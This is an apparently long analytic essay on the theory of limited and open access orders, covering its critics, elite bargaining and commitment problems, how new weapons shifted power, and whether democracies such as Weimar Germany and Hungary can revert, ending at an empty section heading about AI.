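Recent estimates of medieval incomes show growth first in Italy and then in the Low Countries, where independent organisations were strongest. Growth stalled in France and Spain as royal power increased, and in Italy as town leaders joined the elite or began to exploit the countryside. Van Bavel and colleagues see this as evidence that organisations founded by ordinary producers raised output. However, the estimates are rough, and growing trade could also have given merchants the money and the reason to found guilds and towns.

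In the paper's formal model, armed elites can gain from tolerating such organisations. Under its illustrative values, which Van Bavel and colleagues did not estimate from medieval data, a 1 percent rise in effort raises output by 0.6 percent, and producers without any protection keep about 37 percent of what they make. If their organisations shield enough output for them to keep 60 percent, they work harder and output roughly doubles. The combined income of elites and warlords then rises by about 31 percent, although they take a smaller share of output. Any further protection reduces that income.

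The historical evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that lasting organisations came only from elites or needed the state's support. It is weaker evidence against the framework's account of how open access began. Italy and the Low Countries had the strongest independent towns, yet Britain and the United States opened access first. Many of the towns lost their independence to princes with larger armies, which suggests that lasting organisations are not enough to bring about open access without control of armed force.

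### Can politics and the economy open separately?

In *Varieties of Limited Access Orders* (2020), Esther Ademmer, Julia Langbein and Tanja Börzel examined the claim that neither politics nor the economy can stay open for long without the other. They measured political and economic access separately in seven post-Soviet states, including the European Union's eastern neighbours, and identified four types of limited access order.

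They found that the seven post-Soviet states combined different degrees of political and economic access and could still be stable. This counts against the strict claim that political and economic access must always move together. It is less of a problem for the claim about full open access, which none of the seven had reached. Their stability also covers only the few decades since the Soviet Union broke up, and North and colleagues allow for long periods in which the two kinds of access do not match.

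### How much can a few transitions show?

North and colleagues count about 25 countries that have completed the move to open access, and they write in their 2006 paper that only a handful have done so since the Second World War. The book traces the transitions in Britain, France and the United States in some detail.

If all 25 countries met the three doorstep conditions first, and each made the change independently, up to 11 percent of transitions could still happen without the conditions, at 95 percent confidence. If only the three detailed cases count, that upper limit is 63 percent. The true limit is probably between the two, because the 25 countries were not independent: they traded with, fought and copied laws from one another.

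The successful countries also had other features in common, including rising incomes and mass schooling. A researcher who studied only successes could not tell which features mattered. It would help to compare these countries with ones that met the doorstep conditions but remained limited access orders. North and colleagues name few such cases apart from some ancient and Renaissance republics.

### Bates on incentives

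Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist, reviewed *Violence and Social Orders* for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2010. He considered the book important but, as Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn report, objected that it concentrates on describing and classifying societies and explains too little of the forces that produce the patterns. Van Bavel and colleagues cite his related complaint that, because the book does not spell out people's incentives, readers cannot easily work out what problems those people face or which strategies are open to them.

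Later work has partly answered Bates's criticism. The model of elites and warlords specifies what each person gains from each choice, and the violence trap argument explains why a winner would rebuild a simple economy. Neither explains why elites open access to everyone else, and on that question the criticism still holds. North and colleagues suggest several motives, such as tax revenue and the need for soldiers, but they do not say when these outweigh the rents elites would lose.

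### Gray on markets and violence

Gray argues that North and colleagues kept the idealised market of standard economics as their model of the open access order. In their account, large economic organisations in limited access orders are always political, while those in open ones are "only tangentially involved in politics." She points out that large companies in rich countries also use their economic power to influence governments, including through international trade and investment policy. Patents and limited liability redistribute income too, but the theory explains little about who gains from them.

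North and colleagues expect newcomers to compete rents away in open access orders. The IMF test does not show whether this usually happens, because its indicators do not measure how much influence large firms have over the rules.

She also objects that the book contains little about what violence does to its victims, and that it leaves out the possibility that some people fight because war itself makes them rich. The first objection concerns the book's scope and doesn't make its argument false. The second is more damaging, because someone who profits from war will not keep the peace merely to protect his peacetime rents.

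North and colleagues treat the threat of violence as equivalent to violence, because a group that could fight affects politics even if it never does. Gray also objects that this makes it hard to judge how violent a society is. A peaceful country might have no dangerous groups, or it might have several that the government is paying to stay peaceful. The theory applies only in the second case, and counting deaths does not show which case a country is in.

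Gray also objects that the categories are too broad. *In the Shadow of Violence* places Tanzania in the 1970s in the same category as Nazi Germany. This follows from the definition, since both restricted independent organisations, but readers can learn little from it about how safe any particular person or property was in either country.

### Colonies, foreign powers and popular revolt

The book's account of how societies move between orders leaves out colonial conquest, the French Revolution and the world wars. According to Gray, its authors reply that such upheavals often don't change how power is distributed among elites or how elites compete.

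That reply is more plausible for some revolutions than for colonial rule. A conqueror can remove a local elite, take its land and decide which groups may organise, and Khan's account of South Korea shows how the effects can last after the conqueror leaves. The IMF test uses colonial history to sort countries into two groups but does not estimate the effects of colonisation on them.

North and colleagues discuss foreign rivals, who can push elites to limit their own privileges, but leave out foreigners who take part in the bargain by arming or paying one side. Suppose a foreign ally pays a faction as long as it keeps fighting. A domestic share that would once have bought the faction's loyalty may now be too small, even though nothing inside the country has changed. Van Bavel and colleagues give another example, in which French and Spanish kings defeated the independent towns of northern Italy.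 The theory can describe the results of such interventions but cannot explain them from domestic politics alone.

Gray says that people outside the elite appear in the theory mainly as crowds that elites can mobilize. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn found in their model that greater inequality was followed by more democracy, and they suggest that pressure from below can force elites to act. Their evidence has the weaknesses described above, but angry voters also did much to bring about New York's free banking law.

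North and colleagues could answer that elites who give way to avoid a revolt are still acting in their own interest, but elites almost always prefer a concession to losing everything, so this reading makes the claim of self-interest nearly empty. The claim is informative only if it means that elites expected to gain from wider access even without a threat from below. Massachusetts banking fits that version fairly well, but New York does not.

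### The charge of circularity

The idea that a coalition is stable when its members' rents match their capacity for violence can be circular, as can research on postwar deals and holding power. If researchers infer a group's strength from its share of rents or from how a conflict ended, no event can count against the theory.

This is a fault in how people apply the theory and not in the theory itself. Suppose a researcher counts each faction's fighters and income before any conflict and finds the following:

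| Faction | Share of fighters | Share of rents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The theory predicts that B is the most likely to rebel, and that giving B some of C's income should make rebellion less likely. If factions like C rebelled as often as factions like B, that would be evidence against the theory. The number of fighters is only a rough measure of strength, but choosing it in advance makes for a better test than choosing even a perfect measure afterwards.

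Classifying countries is circular if a researcher calls a country an open access order because it is rich and then reports that open access orders are rich. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn avoided this by leaving income out of their scores.

### Which claims have evidence behind them

Some parts of the theory have statistical support, some rest on historical cases that its supporters chose, and some have not been tested directly.

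| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Elite rule of law and lasting organisations go with higher income and democracy | Statistics from about 100 countries, with the direction of cause uncertain |
| Complex economies have fewer coups | Statistics, including a partial check for reverse causation |
| Sharing military power helps peace last | Statistics on fewer than 100 peace agreements, with cause uncertain |
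| Rents keep armed elites from fighting | Case histories and formal models |
| Elites open access for their own benefit | Case histories, with mixed results |
| No country sustains open access without all three doorstep conditions | Case histories only |
| Elite property is safer because its owners can threaten the coalition | Case histories, with no direct statistical test among the studies above |

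The last claim matters most for property. Researchers could test it by following owners of similar farms or firms in one country and recording who had a powerful patron. Some patrons would die of natural causes, which would remove the owners' protection without changing the property. If those owners then lost their assets more often than owners whose patrons survived, the theory would have the direct support it now lacks.

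## How new weapons have shifted bargaining power among elites

Owners may lose their property when the patron who protects them dies, and a whole class of owners may lose theirs when a new weapon makes the fighters who protect them less useful. North and colleagues write that an agreement between armed leaders needs constant adjustment as circumstances change. Adjusting it is especially hard when both sides can see that one will soon be much weaker.

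### Fighting before the balance shifts

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why a side in decline may attack even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is. It fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The rival would like to promise restraint, but nothing would make it keep that promise after the balance had shifted.

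In a hypothetical example, two armed elites have rents of 100 to share in each of two periods. If they fight now, the winner takes all the rents from both periods, but the war destroys 20 percent of them. One side has a 0.7 chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 200 = 112 from war.

Suppose the weakening side's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the next period. Fighting then would bring it only 0.1 × 80 = 8, so its rival will offer it no more than 8. Even if the rival hands over the full 100 today, peace is worth at most 108. Fighting now is worth 112, so the weakening side fights. If its chance falls only to 0.3, it can expect 24 in the next period, so peace can be worth up to 124 and it has no reason to fight. War breaks out if the chance falls below 0.15.

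When the chance falls to 0.1, an extra payment of 4 in the next period would prevent a war that destroys 40. Both sides would gain from that deal, but the rival would have no reason to pay once the other side was weak.

The result also depends on which side makes the offers. Fearon assumes the rising side does. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) has the weakening side make them, so it has to offer its rival only what the rival could win by fighting.

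| Weakening side's chance of winning next period | Most it can get from peace if its rival sets the terms | Most it can get if it sets the terms itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 156 | 176 |
| 0.3 | 124 | 144 |
| 0.15 | 112 | 132 |
| 0.1 | 108 | 128 |

War is worth 112 in every row, so a side that sets the terms stays at peace even if its chance of winning falls to 0.1. An elite that is losing its military advantage but still controls the budget or the courts may therefore accept a change that would lead an elite without that control to fight.

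The example has only one future period, which limits how much the weakening side can lose. Powell also considers rivalries with no final period. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, war is certain when the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the rents that war destroys. This threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of the rents, but only about 5 points if it destroys 5 percent.

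A concession can also shift the balance by itself. A faction that hands over a mountain pass or merges its troops into a rival's army will be weaker in the next round of bargaining. Fearon later showed that two sides can avoid war if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, but the danger comes from a concession that changes it a great deal at once.

### How often such shifts cause wars

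Khan argued that groups often fight to find out who can hold out longer. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that this explains long wars. He cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years, both sides usually know each other's strength well. If they keep fighting, it is more likely because neither can trust the other to keep a settlement.

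Powell also gives a reason to doubt his own explanation. The explanation seems to require very large shifts in power, but a threatened group can often offset part of a shift by spending more on weapons. Fearon similarly doubts that fear of Russia's growing army was enough to produce the First World War, though it made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914.

### Gradual and uncertain changes

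A government can try to disarm its opponents slowly enough that they never have a good moment to fight. Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, models a government that decides in each period how much to offer an armed opposition and how fast to weaken it. The opposition can accept the offer or fight.

The outcome depends on how much the economy would gain once the government was the only armed power. If the gain is small, the government buys off the opposition and eliminates it as fast as it peacefully can. If the gain is large, the government tries to win by force, presumably because it would lose more by waiting. In the story of the two armed leaders, larger gains from peace made the deal stronger. The results differ because both leaders stayed armed, whereas here the gains arrive only after one side has lost its weapons.

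Often nobody knows how strong a group will become. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024), a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources before either side knows how well armed the rebels will be. Both sides then find out, and either can start a war.

Suppose the resources are worth 100 and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. If the rebels' chance of winning were certain to be 50 percent, an offer of 40 would satisfy them. If their chance could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, they might need as much as 0.6 × 80 = 48. The government might also need 48, so a nearly even split would guarantee peace. If the range were 30 to 70 percent, each side might need 56, and no split could satisfy both in every case.

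A little uncertainty therefore helps the rebels, because the government offers them extra to be sure of peace. Taylor finds that with more uncertainty, the government offers less and gambles that the rebels are too weak to object, which makes war more likely. The model covers a single deal, so it leaves out the possibility that both sides adjust the shares as they learn more.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three leaders who share the spoils of office according to their power. Two may join forces to remove the third even though both foresee that they will later turn on each other. A faction with a new weapon may therefore find allies among elites it will later attack.

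### Mounted warriors and feudal lords

Early medieval kings in western Europe could not raise enough tax to pay an army. Charlemagne and other Frankish rulers relied on landholders for military service instead. As armoured horsemen became more important, lords who could supply them gained power over both kings and peasants.

The historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that a small invention, the stirrup, created the feudal nobility within a few decades. Stirrups let a rider put the horse's weight behind a lance strike. White estimated that equipping one such rider cost about as much as twenty oxen. In the eighth century, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to followers who would serve on horseback.

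Most historians now reject such a direct link. Bernard Bachrach argued that stirrups are rare in Frankish graves of the period and that Martel's campaigns depended heavily on sieges and foot soldiers. Chinese and Byzantine horsemen also used stirrups, but the same kind of nobility did not emerge there. The lords' rise probably took closer to three centuries, during which growth in farming and trade also gave landowners more to spend on horses and armour.

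Among the losers, the Church lost land outright, although some of the new holders later paid it rent. Many peasants lost freedoms and got little in return beyond a lord's protection. Kings kept their thrones but had to bargain with lords who commanded their own fighters.

Those bargains may have made kings safer. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long rulers stayed in power in western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similarly short in both regions until some time in the tenth century, then became longer in western Europe, partly because fewer kings were overthrown. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to feudal lords, who could restrain a king and therefore had less need to replace him. Muslim sultans relied more on mamluks, slave soldiers from abroad, which left local landowners with less influence.

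Mounted warfare gave landowners power where the ruler depended on them to supply the horsemen, but not by itself, since Mamluks were also skilled horsemen.

The length of reigns is only an indirect sign of how safe property was, and the two regions differed in other ways. In Europe, for example, the eldest son increasingly inherited the throne, which left fewer claimants to fight over it. The idea of a single feudal system is also controversial. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a discussion of the study, quotes the historian Elizabeth Brown's 1974 call to depose "the tyrant feudalism". Brown objected that the word covers arrangements that differed widely from place to place.

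### Gunpowder and the cost of war

From the fifteenth century, cannon could break the high stone walls that had let a lord defy his king. Defenders answered with low, thick fortifications that were very expensive to build, and rulers needed larger armies to besiege them. Between about 1500 and 1700, bargaining power moved towards rulers who could raise money and towards the people who could supply it.

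In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth examine how rulers respond as money becomes more important for winning wars. In their model, when money matters little, the threat of war discourages a ruler from building a tax system because a conqueror may end up with the revenue. Once money becomes decisive, rulers of united countries invest heavily in taxation, while rulers of divided countries face so much internal resistance that they stop competing. Gennaioli and Voth tested the role of money with data on 374 battles, and the results fit their account.

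Poland is an example of a divided country. Its nobles had access to the same weapons as their neighbours but kept taxes low and the royal army small, partly to protect themselves from their own king. This preserved their bargaining power at home, but Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned the whole country between 1772 and 1795, ending the state that had recognised that power.

French nobles lost their military independence more gradually. In 1626 the crown ordered the demolition of fortified castles away from the frontiers. The owners generally kept their land and their exemption from the main direct tax, and many served as officers in the royal army. Their property came to depend less on castle walls and more on royal privileges, which lasted until the revolution of 1789.

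The main dispute is about cause and effect. Guns made war more expensive, but rulers needed money to buy them, so some historians see larger armies as much as a result of stronger states as a cause of them. The sociologist Charles Tilly adds, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, that ordinary people's resistance to rulers' demands forced rulers to concede protection and limits on their own power. In England, control over taxes gave Parliament similar leverage over the crown.

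### Railways and mass armies

A government without railways could recruit a huge army but had trouble feeding it far from home. Trains could carry hundreds of thousands of men to a frontier within weeks and keep them supplied. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century.

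Onorato and colleagues found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point in the share of people under arms. Their main disagreement is with historians who credit the revolution with creating the mass army, which many accounts date from 1793, when the revolutionary government called on the whole nation to fight. Political ideas may still have affected how willing soldiers were to fight.

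Governments that needed millions of soldiers had reason to treat ordinary men better. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. Wealthy people in the democracies mostly kept their property but paid far more tax. In the United States, which introduced conscription in 1917, the top income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

Conscription did not automatically bring political rights. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Prussia had one of Europe's most effective conscript armies, but until 1918 the voting system for its own parliament favoured rich taxpayers. A conscript has little power by himself because he can be punished for disobedience. Soldiers gained more when they could act together, through unions and parties or by mutiny.

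Russia shows how badly elites could fare when they lost bargaining power. In 1917 soldiers in the capital joined the protests that brought down the tsar. Peasants, including many deserters, then seized estates, and the Bolshevik government abolished private landownership without compensation. The landowners' power collapsed within a year, too quickly for them to negotiate a slower retreat.

### The end of samurai stipends

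Japan's samurai, a hereditary class of warriors, lost their privileges within a decade of 1868. For more than two centuries before then, the Tokugawa family had dominated 250 to 300 regional lords, called daimyo. Most samurai lived in towns on stipends from their lords and worked as officials. In 1868 armies from the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū and Tosa defeated the Tokugawa and established a government led by lower-ranking samurai under the emperor.

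Japan's new Meiji government first secured military force by placing the armies of three domains under the imperial court, then abolished all the domains in 1871 (Yamada 2021, *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*). The lords kept their private assets and received pensions and noble titles. None resisted, partly because office had become a burden. More than three-quarters of the domains had debts larger than their yearly revenue.

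In 1873 Japan's government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's special role as warriors. The roughly 400,000 samurai households made up nearly 5 percent of the population, and their stipends still consumed more than 30 percent of government spending. The government first invited samurai to exchange their stipends for cash and bonds, and about a third of those eligible accepted, for a total of 36 million yen. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and issued bonds worth 174 million yen, an average of about 435 yen across the 400,000 households.

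The terms were harshest for the richest samurai. The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income at 5 percent interest, so the yearly interest replaced only a quarter of the stipend. The smallest became bonds worth up to fourteen years' income at 7 percent, and the interest replaced nearly all of the stipend. But small stipends had paid little, and Yamada reports that the interest was too low for most households to live on. Many samurai also lost their bonds through speculation.

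Four major revolts broke out within a year. The largest was in Satsuma in 1877, where more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government under one of the leaders of the 1868 revolution. The domains that had overthrown the Tokugawa together were now on opposite sides, which is broadly consistent with Polborn and Polborn's model.

The government's conscripts defeated the rebels. Both sides had rifles, but the government could raise more men, move them by steamship and keep them supplied with ammunition. Yamada adds that the revolts were easier to defeat because old divisions between the domains kept the rebels from coordinating, and most samurai did not join them.

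Jobs help explain why so few joined. About 30 percent of former samurai found work in the new state, and at first they held nearly 80 percent of its posts. Others became teachers or started businesses with government loans. In a survey of 342 state-supported businesses, 46 percent did well financially, 19 percent did badly and the rest had mixed outcomes.

Yamada argues that this was not an elite bargain, because the government stripped the old elites of their privileges by force. It then gave useful work to those with money or skills, who were also the most capable of leading a rebellion. He contrasts this with Europe, where reformers had to negotiate with nobles who kept much of their power.

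The contrast fairly describes how the government made its decisions, but the government still paid the samurai 174 million yen when it could have left them with nothing. The payment makes sense if the samurai still had some holding power, since they could rebel and the government needed experienced administrators. The bonds also gave their holders a reason to want the new state to last, because a successful rebellion might have made the bonds worthless.

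The commitment problem explains the timing of the samurai's resistance less well. It implies that they should have fought before the government had trained its conscripts, but most waited until it had abolished their stipends, when their chances were worse. They may not have foreseen how far a government of fellow samurai would go, and they had no common organisation that could have acted sooner.

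### Weapons, taxes and organisation

The same weapons often had different effects in different places. Horsemen strengthened landowners more in France than in Egypt, where the sultans relied on mamluks. Cannon helped French kings more than Polish ones. Both sides in the Satsuma Rebellion had rifles. In each case, the advantage went to whoever could pay for fighters, supply them and keep them loyal.

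New weapons changed which resources were needed to win wars. Armoured cavalry required land, artillery required tax revenue, and mass armies required the cooperation of millions of people. Taxation and organisation largely determined who could provide those resources.

The losers seem to have fared better when the winners still needed them. French nobles could lead regiments, and samurai could run offices and schools. Russia's new rulers wanted the landowners' estates but not their cooperation. Speed probably also mattered, because a slow change gives an elite time to find another role, although in Japan many of the losers ended up with jobs and some compensation even after a rapid change. These cases are too few and too different to separate the two explanations.

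People can keep the power they gained through a weapon after that weapon becomes less useful. Onorato and colleagues found that mass armies became less useful in the late twentieth century, when militaries could strike accurately from a distance, and autonomous weapons may further reduce the need for soldiers. Citizens of rich democracies kept the vote when their governments stopped conscripting them. But those governments still depended on them for taxes and work, so this is little evidence of what would happen if governments stopped needing those too.

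## Whether an open access order can revert

Governments in rich democracies still need their citizens' taxes and work, which is one reason North and colleagues expect open access to last. In 2013 they wrote that no country had ever reversed its transition. Reckendrees (2014) quotes that statement in *Weimar Germany* and argues that Germany was an earlier counterexample.

### What keeps access open

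Open societies have many organisations that can resist a government. North and colleagues (2006) point out that a trade association or a club has already persuaded its members to act together, so it can turn to politics quickly if the government harms them. A group that demands too many privileges also provokes others that normally ignore its affairs. This protection fails if a ruler can ban organisations, cut off their money or win over the largest ones.

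As with control of the army, these organisations need clear limits to defend. Everyone notices a cancelled election, but a ruler who stretches emergency powers or changes one law at a time gives opponents no obvious moment to act.

Losing an election must also be bearable, which it was not for Chile's landowners in 1973. Constitutions therefore protect most property and rights from the winner. The state can still be large. According to the 2009 book, government averages 53 percent of national output in the richest countries, against 27 percent where incomes are $2,000 to $5,000 a head. Rich countries distribute much of this money under general rules, such as those for pensions. Losing an election matters more if ministers can choose who receives it.

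If a government favours its friends too much, owners can move their capital abroad and skilled workers can leave. They lose this protection if the government controls the border and foreign exchange, and a farm or a mine cannot move at all. A ruler may even want his critics to leave.

Favouritism can also cost the government tax revenue. Suppose a monopoly raises the income of a minister's friends by 10 but lowers the country's total income by 30. A government that taxes all income at 40 percent loses 12. One that taxes it at 10 percent and lives mainly on oil loses only 3, so it has less reason to refuse the monopoly. North and colleagues cite Vladimir Putin, who abandoned economic reform once it was clear that oil prices would keep rising.

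These protections overlap, so an open order can survive the failure of one. But lost investment and revenue may take years to weaken a government, and the next election may be years away. North and colleagues make an exception for a "constitutional coup" that changes the rules quickly. Most of the protections also depend on people being free to organise, so a ruler with enough force to prevent that, or to ignore protests, could disable several at once.

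### Why citizens have to react together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs support from some groups but not all, so he can violate one group's rights and stay in power if the others remain loyal.

Suppose merchants and farmers each own property worth 100. The ruler takes 30 from the merchants and gives 10 of it to the farmers. Protesting costs each group 5. If both groups protest, the ruler falls and the merchants get their 30 back, but if only one does, he survives.

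The merchants will protest if they see at least a one-in-six chance that the farmers will join them. The farmers have less reason to act, because a successful protest would cost them the 10 as well as the 5. But if they stay quiet, the ruler may take 30 from them next year, a loss worth 27 today at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. The table shows how likely that loss must be for them to join a protest they know the merchants will support.

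| Ruler's gift to the farmers | Cost of protesting | Farmers protest if their chance of being next is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 15 | 93% |
| 10 | 20 | They never protest |

A ruler can therefore keep the farmers quiet by sharing the proceeds with them or by making protest dangerous. He may also survive a joint protest. With a gift of 10 and a protest cost of 5, even farmers who were certain to be next would stay at home if the protest had less than about a 29 percent chance of removing him. That chance depends partly on whether soldiers obey him, as it did in South Korea in 2024.

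Weingast concludes that limits on a ruler last only if obeying them is in his own interest. Merchants and farmers may disagree about what the limits should be, so a constitution helps by giving them one standard to defend. But it cannot make the farmers care about the merchants' property if they feel safe themselves.

### Germany before and after 1933

The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, had most of the features of an open access order. Anyone could register a company or found a party, all men and women aged 20 or over could vote, and the courts were independent. The government had brought violent right-wing groups under control by 1923, and in 1926 it dismissed the army's commander. Reckendrees concludes that Germany was an open access order from 1924 to 1930, but North and colleagues place the country's transition in the 1950s.

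When right-wing forces attempted a coup in Germany in 1920, the army command stayed neutral, but unions and many industrialists united in support of the new republic. A general strike helped defeat the coup within days.

This alliance broke up as the economy worsened. Employers had accepted unions and the eight-hour day in 1918, partly to avoid a socialist revolution, and many came to think they had conceded too much. In 1928 heavy industry locked out about 240,000 workers. The last coalition with a majority fell in 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance, and later chancellors governed by presidential decree. North and colleagues expect a shrinking economy to weaken governments that hand out privileges, but in Germany the Depression weakened the parties that were defending democracy.

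President Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933, although the Nazis and their nationalist allies had won only 41.4 percent of the vote in November. This gave the Nazis control of the police in Prussia, the largest state. The government suspended civil liberties after a fire at the parliament building, and in March parliament passed a law that let the cabinet legislate without it. By the summer the government had dissolved the unions and every party except the Nazis, which removed the organisations that could have led a joint protest. Many of these steps had a legal form, which made it harder to see when to resist.

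Whether Germany reverted depends on what counts as an open access order. Six years is a short time for people to learn to trust new institutions, and parts of the army, the bureaucracy and business never accepted democracy. However, one feature of an open access order, according to North and colleagues, is that open politics and open markets keep each other open. Reckendrees objects that if this is a requirement, no open access order can fail, because failure would prove that it had never been one. He concedes that the difference between a failed open order and a very mature limited one may be a matter of degree.

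The book's evidence from the Depression has a similar weakness. It contrasts Britain, France and the United States, which adapted without collapsing, with Argentina and Brazil, which had coups. Germany, where democracy collapsed in 1933, would be a counterexample if it counted as an open access order. An open access order can also end through foreign conquest, as France's did in 1940.

Political connections became valuable almost immediately. Ferguson and Voth studied 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange in *Betting on Hitler*. They counted a firm as connected if it, its managers or its supervisory board members had given the Nazis money or important political help. About one firm in seven was connected, including many of the largest. Connected and unconnected shares had risen by similar amounts between November 1932 and January 1933. From January to March, the connected ones did 5 to 8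 percent better.

Share prices measure what investors expected, not what firms later received. The other firms' shares barely moved on average, so investors do not seem to have feared a general seizure of property.

Some business leaders helped end political competition. On 20 February 1933 Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's ministers, told a group of them that the coming election would "surely be the last one for the next 10 years." The meeting set up a campaign fund of three million marks. Like the farmers in the example, these owners expected to gain from a ruler who threatened other people, but they were not permanently safe either. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate and early donor, broke with Hitler and fled in 1939, and the state confiscated his fortune.

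Jewish owners lost nearly all their property in stages. The Nazis organised a boycott of Jewish shops in April 1933. Over the next five years, threats and lost business drove many owners to sell for far less than their firms were worth. In 1938 the government made Jews register their assets, imposed a collective levy of one billion marks after the November pogrom, and forced the remaining owners to sell. From late 1941 it confiscated the property of the Jews it deported.

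Emigrants kept little of this wealth. A tax that an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to stop capital flight took a quarter of larger fortunes. Exchange controls took most of the rest, and by 1939 emigrants lost about 96 percent of the money they transferred abroad.

Most other owners kept their property. In the mid-1930s the state sold its shares in several large banks to private investors. The whole country had lost its democracy in 1933, but it was mainly Jews and the government's opponents who lost the security of their property.

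### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary is a weaker test of reversion, because by 2010 it had been a democracy for only twenty years and may never have completed the move to open access. It did have competitive elections, independent courts and European Union membership when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament that year, enough to replace the constitution.

Orbán's government transferred property mainly through laws and contracts. It took over private pension savings worth about a tenth of a year's national output by telling savers that they would earn no further state pension if they stayed in private funds. In 2013 it restricted tobacco sales to licensed shops. Thousands of sellers could no longer sell tobacco, and people close to Fidesz received many of the licences. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Hungary had violated the property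 rights of a family that lost its licence.

Companies owned by Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, won many public contracts, and by 2018 he was the richest person in Hungary. That year, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review.

None of this required mass violence, and most people kept their homes, farms and businesses. Owners who depended on a licence, a public contract or a regulator were most at risk. Several of the expected protections were also weak. European Union grants were worth several percent of national output in some years, so the government depended less on a healthy economy. Open borders let dissatisfied Hungarians leave instead of organising at home.

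Some protections against reversion worked slowly in Hungary. The European Union froze much of the country's funding in 2022, inflation averaged about 17 percent in 2023, and growth almost stopped. In 2024 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, took over a tiny party called Tisza and led it to about 30 percent of the vote in the European election. Tisza defeated Fidesz in the national election of April 2026, and Magyar became prime minister.

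In 2022 the European Parliament called Hungary an "electoral autocracy". Orbán had made the contest unfair, but he had not stopped a new party from organising, and he gave up office when he lost. In Germany after the summer of 1933, the opposition could not organise a party or win office through an election.

The new government wants to recover some of the private fortunes built up under Orbán and the public assets that his system moved out of state hands. In July 2026 parliament created a national office to do this, with Fidesz voting against, according to Novinky.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili zřízení úřadu pro vymáhání a ochranu veřejného majetku* (2026). According to Portfolio.hu's *Harmadszorra fut neki az ország az elszámoltatásnak* (2026), similar attempts to hold past governments to account after 1990 and 2010 disappointed the public.

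Magyar has promised that the office will ignore party membership and rank (Lengyel, *Magyar*, 2026). Its head, Anna Unger, said in December that nobody could feel untouchable while it existed (Euronews, *Unger Anna*, 2026). If the courts judge everyone's assets by the same test, the recoveries could make property rights more impersonal. But if the office pursues only Fidesz's friends, owners may conclude that each election decides who keeps their property, and the next government to face defeat would have more reason to cling to power.

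### How rich owners can close markets

Orbán used political power to create wealthy allies. Bas van Bavel, one of the critics who studied medieval guilds and towns, argues that people who grow rich in open markets can also capture the state. His 2016 book *The Invisible Hand?* compares early medieval Iraq, northern and central Italy, and the Low Countries.

In his account, revolts and local self-organisation first spread land and rights fairly widely. Open markets in land, labour and credit then raised output. Over generations, the most successful families accumulated land and government debt, used their wealth to gain office and changed the rules in their favour. They invested less in production and more in finance and political influence, and growth slowed. In Florence, the richest 1 percent of households owned about a quarter of the recorded wealth in 1427. The Medici, a banking family,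 came to dominate the city's government in 1434.

This contradicts the expectation that people with independent wealth will defend open access. Large owners may support general rules while they are gaining wealth and prefer privileges once they are dominant. They can obtain those privileges without an army by buying the debt a government depends on.

The cases are less conclusive about modern countries. None of the three societies was an open access order by North and colleagues' standard, and most of their people never had a vote. Wars and changing trade routes also contributed to their decline. And many smaller owners lost their land through debt or sale, which can make a society very unequal without putting property at risk of seizure.

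### Democratic decline and property

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that 41 percent of the world's people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2005. The share living in autocracies rose from 50 to 74 percent, and only 7 percent now live in liberal democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the report. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for most of the rise in the autocracies' share. North and colleagues had always classed India as a limited access order, so its decline is not a case of an open access order reverting.

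The changes in rich countries are more relevant. Six of the ten countries that the V-Dem Institute newly lists as declining are in Europe and North America, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while its election scores remained stable.

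These figures do not show how many owners lost property. Singapore has protected property well under a single ruling party since 1959, and an elected majority can vote to confiscate an unpopular group's land. In the United States, a weaker Congress would endanger owners if a president could fine particular firms or cancel their contracts at will, and the courts did not stop him. As long as elections remain competitive, the owners he harms can still support his opponents.

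## How AI could concentrate coercive power in one faction

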